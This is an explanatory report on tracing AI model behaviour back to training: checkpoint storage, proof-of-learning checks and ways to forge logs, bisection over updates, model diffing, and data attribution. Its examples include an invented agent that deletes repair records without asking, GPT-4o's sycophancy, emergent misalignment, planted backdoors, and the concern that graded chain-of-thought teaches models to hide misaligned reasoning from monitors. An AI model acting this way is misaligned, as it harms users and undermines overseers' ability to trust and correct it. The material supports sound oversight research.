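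*DASH* calls deterministic training an increasingly standard practice in industry, and DeepSeek reports using it throughout V4's training with minimal loss of speed, but AMD recommends its deterministic mode only for debugging and validation. AMD's guide also shows that a log entry reading "deterministic: on" doesn't prove that a run can be reproduced exactly. For models built like DeepSeek-V4, AMD's two main switches did not control some of the model's own routines, and two of those routines made the results differ between runs. The configuration that gave matching results can handle only short texts. A developer who wants to be sure that training is deterministic has to run the same steps twice and compare the results.

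Retracing a reinforcement learning run also requires deterministic rollouts, which slow generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a 2026 overview, reports that an early method of deterministic generation reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version by the SGLang team reduced it by about 34%. The SGLang team also worked with another project to extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page gives the settings for doing this with a half-billion-parameter model.

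Companies have a commercial reason to pay for such records. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to compare two training runs bit by bit and find the first point at which they differ. The tool has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production, including hardware faults that silently corrupted the calculation. An investigator who checked only the data and rewards could miss such a fault, because both would be in order.

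### How much storage a year of updates takes

The following figures are illustrative and assume a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained with Adam in the common mixed-precision arrangement. *LLMTailor* lists 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights, 4 for a more precise master copy and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages, which adds up to 14 bytes per parameter.

| What the developer keeps | One copy | One year |
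|---|---|---|
| Full training state, daily | 980 GB | about 358 TB |
| Weights only, daily | 140 GB | about 51 TB |
| Weights daily and full state weekly | 140 GB or 980 GB | about 102 TB |
| Full training state every five hours | 980 GB | about 1,717 TB |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a model of this size because it leaves out the working weights, which software can recreate by rounding the master copy. Other training methods need less; OPEN-1B used 10 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, a single state of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, would take up about 22 TB. Rollouts, training data and logs need additional storage.

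A company that trains models of this size can probably afford to store 358 TB, but it will be tempted to delete some of the checkpoints. If it keeps only one a week, it can't test the checkpoint that acted unless that was one it kept. It can also date a new tendency only to within a week. If a tendency appeared on Tuesday and disappeared on Thursday, between two saves, none of the saved models would show it.

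How much of this is permanent depends on the other records. With exact data and deterministic software, the developer can recompute any missing checkpoint from the last state saved before it, using more computing time in exchange for less storage. Otherwise, the developer can't recover a deleted checkpoint. The option in the third row of the table is a sensible compromise, because it preserves every model that went into service and leaves at most a week of training to replay from the nearest full state. The developer could also check the replay against the daily weights.

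Compression can reduce the storage needed, with some loss. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer values by 2. If those ratios held here, a year of daily states would take about 157 TB. But part of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, which would prevent a bit-for-bit replay. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes saving only a few of a model's layers at each checkpoint. A model assembled from these partial checkpoints can mix layers from different moments, so it may never have existed during training.

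### Developers who publish their records

Some developers already keep and publish most of the inventory. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a suite of models for studying how language models change over training. The Allen Institute for AI has since gone further with its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of the full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers can use these to run experiments that would be impossible with only the finished model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems to see how the stage of training affects what further reinforcement learning can bring out.

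In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the checkpoints from every stage, the tokens actually used to train the base models, and the datasets for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper also shows that a model's history can branch. In one stage, they trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and merged the results. Later, they ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. An investigator who replayed only one branch would not get the released model, and some behaviour might result from how the developer chose among the candidates. A complete update history would therefore include merges, rejected versions and the test scores used to choose between versions.

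These releases show that the records can be kept for a moderately sized model, but they don't prove that the published data produced the published weights. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who followed such a recipe exactly would still get slightly different weights, and could not tell whether rounding or an undisclosed ingredient caused the difference.

### Checking whether a record is true

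Most training records come from the developer, so outsiders need a way to test them. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed one. The developer saves a series of checkpoints, the list of examples it used between them, signatures of those examples and the training settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the test as

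*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here *xᵢ* is the batch of training examples, *g* is the training procedure, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the verifier reruns only selected segments, so the check takes far less computation than the training did.

The tolerance ε allows for rounding, but it also lets a dishonest developer cheat. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how a forger can replace some training examples with others that produce almost the same update, so that the log passes the test while listing the wrong data. Shavit notes other attacks that evade the original way of choosing segments. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a simpler trick, where the developer trains on private data first and starts the record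 afterwards. A verifier can require the record to begin with random weights, but this doesn't help with a product such as Composer 2, which started from another company's model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning has to resist only cheats who spend less computing power than the original training took, whereas theirs has to resist any attack that is computationally feasible. Their defence against forged logs is to make the developer commit to the order of the data in advance, so that it cannot search afterwards for convenient substitutes. A developer that trains on live use cannot commit to conversations that haven't happened yet. It could still publish a digest of each batch just before the update.

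Since 2025, researchers have tried to shrink or remove the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each operation and narrows a dispute to a single operation. In *Verde* (2025), several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged. An honest party always wins, provided that honest runs match bit for bit. After an incident there is usually only one original run, so someone else would need the data and computing power to repeat it. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is how an auditor can check an AI chip's calculation on an ordinary processor.

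OPEN-1B removes the tolerance. Gensyn published a digest of the data, weights, optimizer values and gradients at every step, and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor with one machine can rerun a single step by doing the work of all 48 chips in sequence, and the resulting digest must match the published one exactly. Computing the digests took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the training time at full scale. The audit depends on a proprietary library of reproducible operations, so an auditor has to rely on software from the company under audit. Small deceptions are also hard to catch by sampling. Auditors who check a random 1% of the steps have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 falsified steps, but only a 1% chance of finding the falsified step if there is just one. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour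 that a particular input sets off. They therefore want many auditors to cover the whole run between them.

All these methods require someone outside the company to handle its weights and data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests a trusted third party, legally bound to secrecy. For a product that gets a new checkpoint every few hours, the third party would have to collect digests before any incident, since the developer could otherwise rewrite the record afterward.

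## Finding the update that introduced the behaviour

Replaying training takes a lot of compute, so investigators first need to know which stretch to replay. If the developer has kept its old checkpoints, investigators can find when the behaviour first appeared by putting some of them, not necessarily all, in the situation that led to the incident.

### Searching the saved checkpoints

Software engineers face the same problem when a program stops working after thousands of small edits. They usually use bisection, which Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) describe in *BISCEPTER*. The engineer starts with an old version that lacks the fault and a recent one that has it, then tests the version halfway between. If that version has the fault, the fault entered there or earlier; otherwise, it entered later. Repeating this halves the number of candidates each time, so finding one update among *n* takes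 about log₂ *n* tests.

In the invented case of the deleted repair records, suppose the developer knows that the 1 October checkpoint asked before deleting anything and the 14 June checkpoint did not. The developer released 256 daily updates in between. If each test halves the number of updates left to check, eight tests are enough to find the one that introduced the behaviour, since 2⁸ = 256.

| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Updates still under suspicion |
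|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 February | Asks first | 128 |
| 2 | 11 April | Asks first | 64 |
| 3 | 13 May | Asks first | 32 |
| 4 | 29 May | Deletes | 16 |
| 5 | 21 May | Deletes | 8 |
| 6 | 17 May | Asks first | 4 |
| 7 | 19 May | Asks first | 2 |
| 8 | 20 May | Deletes | 1 |

The search ends at the update of 20 May. Every test has to use the same context, serving software and settings. Otherwise a change in the system prompt could look like a change in the weights.

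These tests need few responses because the faulty checkpoints delete the folder most of the time. Detecting a rare behaviour takes far more. If a model does something once in 1,000 responses, the chance of missing it in *n* responses is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. Eight tests of that size take 24,000 responses.

Even that may be too few, because if a test misses the behaviour in a faulty checkpoint, the search moves to the wrong half of the updates and never returns. Three of the tests in the table were on faulty checkpoints, so with a 95% chance of success on each, the whole search would succeed 86% of the time (0.95³). If the very first update had been responsible, all eight tests would have been on faulty checkpoints, and the search would succeed only 66% of the time. To have a 95% chance of success even then, the investigators would need about 5,050 responses per test,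 or roughly 40,000 in all.

Older checkpoints may also show the behaviour occasionally. If an update raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 responses from an earlier checkpoint would have a 26% chance of containing at least one example. The investigators would then have to compare rates, which takes larger samples than checking whether the behaviour occurs at all.

One way to save on sampling is to exaggerate whatever the update changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is an interpretability company) does this with the scores *z* that the two models give to each possible next token:

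*z*(amplified) = *z*(after) + α[*z*(after) − *z*(before)]

A larger α makes the exaggeration stronger. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified version gave one once in 30. An investigator would need about 90 responses instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

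Goodfire warns that amplification finds behaviours but overestimates how common they are. Amplification can also date the onset of a behaviour too early. Before one stage of reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, and by the end of the stage it complied once in 100. When the stage was 5% complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The change had started by then, but a user of that checkpoint would almost certainly never have seen it.

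Investigators can also weight the search towards recent versions. Gao and colleagues examined 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that half of the faults had entered within the most recent 0.69% of a project's history. Favouring recent versions cut the number of tests by about a quarter. These statistics come from ordinary software, where a single test usually reveals whether a fault is present. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 responses could go unnoticed for much longer.

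### When the behaviour comes and goes

Bisection relies on a fault persisting once it has appeared. Suppose a behaviour arrives with update 40, disappears at update 90 and returns at update 200. Investigators first test checkpoint 128 and don't see the behaviour, so they discard the first 128 updates and eventually arrive at update 200. This is a real onset, but they will never examine the data or rewards in update 40, which may have originally taught the behaviour.

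An update can suppress a behaviour even when its training data is unrelated to that behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Only 35 more training steps on correct health advice reduced such answers to 0.5%. The retrained model was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code, so the health advice had hidden part of the problem.

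A safer plan is to test checkpoints at regular intervals across the whole period and plot the rate. Testing every sixteenth of the 256 checkpoints would take 48,000 responses at 3,000 per test, twice as many as bisection, and could still miss an episode shorter than 16 updates. Statistical methods can then find where the rate shifted. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses one called CUSUM to find when a model starts to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. CUSUM keeps a running total of departures from the expected value and signals a change when the total grows too large. The paper's saved checkpoints become sparser as training goes on, so it can date late changes less precisely than early ones.

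Some behaviours develop gradually over many updates. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change between consecutive checkpoints that exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 10 percentage points. Fifty updates that each added one point would never cross that threshold, although together they would add 50 points. With a new checkpoint every five hours, this could happen in less than two weeks.

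Outsiders have no old checkpoints to search, so they have to rely on monitoring that was already running. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that finds short prompts to which a model gives different answers on repeated tries, even at temperature zero. A small change in the weights is likely to change how often each answer appears. At a cost of $2.20 a year, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The next-best method that used only the model's outputs scored 0.61.

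### Several changes in one update

The update that introduced a behaviour may combine many changes. One example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it said that a new reward based on users' clicks, together with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

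Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so it had no past scores to show when the behaviour began. It has since promised to add such tests and to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

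When OpenAI restored the previous weights, the more balanced answers returned, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. The evidence is slightly weaker because the company had changed the system prompt the night before. More importantly, a rollback reverses every change in the update at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

To separate the effects of the changes in an update, a developer would have to train versions with different combinations of them. The three changes that OpenAI named (user feedback, memory and fresher data) give 2³ = 8 combinations, and an update with ten changes would give 1,024. Leaving out one change at a time takes fewer training runs but can mislead. If any two of the three changes were enough to cause sycophancy, it would persist whichever one was removed, and none of them would appear to be responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't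 describe any such retraining. The feedback reward is a plausible cause, since people often approve of answers that agree with them, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Comparing the models before and after

Investigators who have found the update can also compare the model before and after it. Researchers call this model diffing, after diff, the tool programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

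The simplest way to find the update is to compare what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. A language model then proposes differences, in the form "Model A does X more", and a second step checks each proposal against the answers. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features, but it can only find differences that those prompts bring out.

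Investigators can compare the weights directly by subtracting one checkpoint from the other, but this leaves billions of small numbers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes behind a fine-tuned behaviour lie in very few directions. Its method isolates behaviours that researchers had planted by keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences.

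Much of the research compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into features, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues used one to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 requests with bad answers, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and used 44 test questions to compare the models before and after.

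Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

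The first step found only an association, because many features can change alongside a behaviour without contributing to it. Steering tests for causation, and it is more convincing when strengthening a feature produces the behaviour and suppressing the feature reduces it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes an "American exceptionalism" feature in one of Meta's Llama models. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can evidently produce the behaviour, but this result doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

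Ranking features by how much they changed can also miss important ones. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead took pairs of answers that one model gave to the same prompt, one showing the behaviour and one not, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference. The 100 features that ranked highest by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 that had changed most between models. In one of their two cases, the model sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, which resembles GPT-4o's fault. Because the method selects features using a single model, investigators could use it even if the earlier checkpoint no longer existed, but they couldn't use it alone to determine when the behaviour began.

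Features may also reveal a problem before ordinary tests do. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. An investigator who tracked the feature across checkpoints might therefore trace a behaviour to an earlier checkpoint than one who tracked only the answers.

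Real updates are harder to study than the ones in these experiments. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew which behaviour to look for, that it was easy to reproduce, and that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning is much easier to identify. The researchers gave an AI agent the differences in activations between 33 fine-tuned models and their originals, measured on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But when the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the first agent lost its advantage and generally failed. Broad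 training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace. Commercial updates probably resemble these harder cases.

A new feature in the later model is also weak evidence of where that feature came from. According to Anthropic, one comparison can turn up thousands of features found in only one of the models, and the method does not determine their origin. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences can come from how the comparison tool was trained. As a partial remedy, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes retraining the autoencoder in stages to separate the effect of new data from the effect of new weights. This requires both checkpoints and the datasets used to train them, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability. Anthropic suggested that model diffing might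 have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but it had not yet tried its new tool on a frontier model.

Another useful control is a placebo update. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small model on bad medical advice and another, with the same settings, on good advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies. Bad advice lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while good advice made no significant difference. So the drop came from the content of the advice rather than from medical fine-tuning in general. Copying activations at a single layer from the original model into the copy trained on bad advice restored 11.8 percentage points. To test whether one reward caused a harmful tendency, an investigator could similarly repeat the update with a harmless reward in its place.

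### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI had to trace its models' frequent mentions of goblins through several releases. The inquiry began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. Staff decided to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

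The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked it to the "Nerdy" personality, which had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This suggested that the training for that personality may have been the cause. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the words had no effect on the reward.

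That explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions occurred without it. OpenAI therefore measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The company concluded that the tic had spread beyond the prompt, and described how later training could reinforce it. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so it became more common in rollouts. Some rollouts then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to produce it.

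OpenAI retired Nerdy in March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with the goblins. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress it. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention such creatures.

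The findings differ in how much they show about causes.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 | An association in time. Users' questions may have changed as well |
| Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of mentions | An association. People who chose Nerdy may have asked more playful questions |
| The Nerdy reward usually scored creature words higher on the same task | Direct evidence of an incentive, but not of how much it changed the model |
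| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt | An association that fits the idea of spread. Something else in the same training could have raised both |
| Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy | Evidence of cause, because OpenAI changed something and the behaviour changed. It concerns the personality in use, not the training |

Together, this evidence makes OpenAI's explanation very likely, but the company's account lacks a comparison between training runs that differ only in whether they used the Nerdy reward. Researchers can study the spread of such a habit more directly by planting it themselves, so that they know its origin. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) does this with a small model instructed to mention a goblin in every answer. It uses the model's answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts as training data, after removing any that left the goblin out.

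A simple bisection could also have pointed to the wrong update in this case. Mentions of goblins became rarer in March and more common again with GPT-5.5, so a search between those two points could have attributed the behaviour to the new model when its source was older. Finding that source required tracing words through the fine-tuning data. Training-data attribution tries to do a more complex version of this for behaviours that aren't marked by such distinctive words.

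### Reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but in another inquiry OpenAI had to look for something that training might have taught its models to leave out. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions or cheating. If a grader sees the reasoning and gives lower scores for alarming thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing what it does. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

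OpenAI built a system to detect violations of this rule, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of several recently released models. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains the evidence and its limits. It also notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

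OpenAI had two main reasons to think that the accident had done little harm. First, letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. Second, a score for how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not affected this score. That is stronger evidence, because it compares two versions of the same training. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

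The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. But the tests could have missed a small, specific effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning and its overall score stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or something similarly worrying.

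Ruling this out requires knowing how much pressure the training applied and how much it takes to change a model's reasoning. Redwood Research attempted a rough calculation of the first. The published comparisons could not exclude that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of cases. The reviewer guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training involved ten trillion tokens; 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion, which could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the question has used. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not set a firm upper limit on the effect.

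OpenAI also cited a series of experiments in which it had deliberately graded reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models, yet the properties OpenAI measured did not change. The reviewer found this persuasive for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different speed, so the reviewer asked for experiments aimed at them.

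OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. Even so, the reviewer wrote that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of being selective with its facts.

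## Tracing behaviour to training examples

After investigators find the faulty update, they still have a great deal of data to search. In the invented case of the deleted repair records, the update of 20 May might have used 100,000 rollouts, with no distinctive word like "goblin" to search for. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour, so that investigators know which ones to examine.

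### What it means to contribute

Most methods define an example's contribution by comparison with a training run that never took place. Suppose the developer had left out one example, *z*, and otherwise trained in the same way. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the difference this would have made as a leave-one-out score:

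τ(*z*) = *f*(θ without *z*) − *f*(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer actually obtained, and *f* is a numerical measure of the behaviour. For the property firm's agent, *f* could be the log probability of the command that deleted the folder. A negative score would then mean the agent would have been less likely to issue the command if *z* had been absent.

Some behaviours have no fixed wording to measure. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library of attribution methods, describes a way to measure them. The investigator samples several responses to a prompt that brings out the behaviour and has another model score how strongly each response shows it. The investigator then uses the scores to weight the responses in the measurement.

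Computing the leave-one-out score exactly takes one retraining per example, or 100,000 retrainings for the update of 20 May. Practical methods estimate the score instead.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. It works out what would happen if *z* counted very slightly less in training, and assumes that removing *z* altogether would have a proportionally larger effect. For a model trained on *N* examples, the predicted change in *f* is

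Δ*f* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

- **∇*L*(*z*, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The loss is the model's error on an example, and the gradient gives the rate at which that error changes with each weight. If no small change in the weights would reduce or increase the error, the gradient is zero and the example has no influence.
- ***H***, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, is large in directions where the data hardly constrain the weights, so that one example can move them a long way.
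- **∇*f*(θ)** gives the rate at which the measured behaviour changes with each weight. The superscript T means that its entries are multiplied by those of the vector to its right and added up.
- **1/*N*** is the example's share of the average loss.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight, θ. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and let the loss on each be half its squared distance from θ. Training then sets θ to the mean, which is 4. If the behaviour of interest is θ itself, ∇*f* is 1. *H* is also 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The formula predicts that removing 9 would change the mean by −5/3, or about −1.67. The actual change is −2.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

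The prediction has the right sign but is a third too small. If the number 9 has weight *w*, the mean is (3 + 9*w*)/(2 + *w*), which falls increasingly fast as *w* goes from 1 to 0. The formula extends the slope at *w* = 1 as a straight line, so it misses this acceleration. The error is smaller in a larger dataset, because removing one number barely changes the slope. For *N* numbers with a mean of 4, removing a 9 changes the mean by −5/(*N* − 1), while the formula gives −5/*N*. With 100 numbers, those are −0.0505 and −0.0500. The error grows again if investigators estimate the effect of removing a large group.

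The formula is harder to apply to a language model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers. Practical methods such as EK-FAC use a compact approximation instead. The formula also assumes that training reached a unique best set of weights, which rarely happens with large models. The most serious weakness for a continually updated model, noted by Bae and colleagues, arises when a developer trains on one dataset and then on another. The formula pools the two and assumes that the final weights are the best for both, although the model may have forgotten some of the first.

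### Following the path of training

Other methods use the training steps the model actually took. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simplest of these, TracIn. In basic gradient descent, a training step on *z* changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), where η is the learning rate, or step size. If *q* is the behaviour under investigation, written as a test example, the step changes the loss on *q* by about −η∇*L*(*q*)·∇*L*(*z*). The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. In a model with two weights, gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss on *q* falls by about 0.05, so the step made the behaviour more probable.

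Nobody wants to store the weights after every step, so the usual version adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints *c*:

TracIn(*z*, *q*) ≈ Σ_c η_c ∇*L*(*q*, θ_c)·∇*L*(*z*, θ_c)

It needs those checkpoints, the learning rates, the training data, and a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that it may be less accurate because it ignores the training steps between checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that it gives two identical examples the same score even if they had different effects because the model was trained on them at different times. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), a few examples with unusually large gradients can also get inflated scores. Some researchers therefore compare only the directions of the gradients.

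TracIn also leaves out how later training alters the change an example made to the model. In a model with one weight and a loss of curvature *h*, each later step multiplies that change by 1 − η*h*. If η*h* is 0.1, only 12% of the change is left after 20 steps. Unrolling methods follow an example's effect through all the later steps, but in their plain form they need the weights from every step. SOURCE, an approximate version by Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It used six checkpoints in their experiments. The segments can correspond to separate stages of training, so an investigator can use SOURCE to study an example from an earlier stage.

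*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does the calculation exactly. It gives every training example a weight *w*, which is 1 if the run used the example and 0 if it did not, and treats the whole run as a function from these weights to the final behaviour. It then works backwards from the last step, loading the training state and batch for each step to calculate how much each example's weight affected the result. This gives the exact slope at *w* = 1. The remaining approximation is to assume that the behaviour changes in a straight line as *w* goes from 1 to 0, as in the example of the mean.

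*GUILD* (2026) explains how to do this without saving every state, by replaying the steps between a few saved checkpoints. MAGIC therefore needs the full training state, the exact batches and a replay that reproduces the original run. Each behaviour takes three to five times as much computation as the training did, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

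Most earlier methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average, because repeated training runs can differ. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, holds the random seeds and data order fixed and predicts how one particular model would have turned out. That prediction is usually more relevant after an incident, because a particular model acted. The average would matter more to a developer who plans to retrain from scratch.

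The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight has a small, regular effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and although researchers can often modify them beforehand, an investigator cannot modify a run that has already happened. This may be less of a problem for updates to an existing model, since Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of earlier training were enough to make the rest smooth.

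### Checking predictions against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is to remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and measure how its behaviour changes. Researchers then compare the ranking of these measured effects with the ranking the method predicted. The correlation between the two rankings, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing.

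Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and compared the predictions for 50 test passages. They did not include TracIn.

| Method | Records it needs | Main cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | One checkpoint and the training data | Estimating the curvature, plus a gradient for every example; reusable for later questions | 0.26 |
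| TracIn | Several checkpoints, learning rates and the training data | A gradient for every example at every checkpoint | Not tested |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, the training data and the training settings | A curvature estimate at every checkpoint | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | Full training state, exact batches and deterministic software | Three to five times the original training for each behaviour | 0.98 |

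A score of 0.26 is better than guessing, but far too low to show that a particular example caused the behaviour. MAGIC did almost as well on a larger model, scoring 0.97 when Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of Gemma-2B's fine-tuning data. The methods they compared it with did no better than guessing. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because its linear approximation doesn't hold as well for such large changes.

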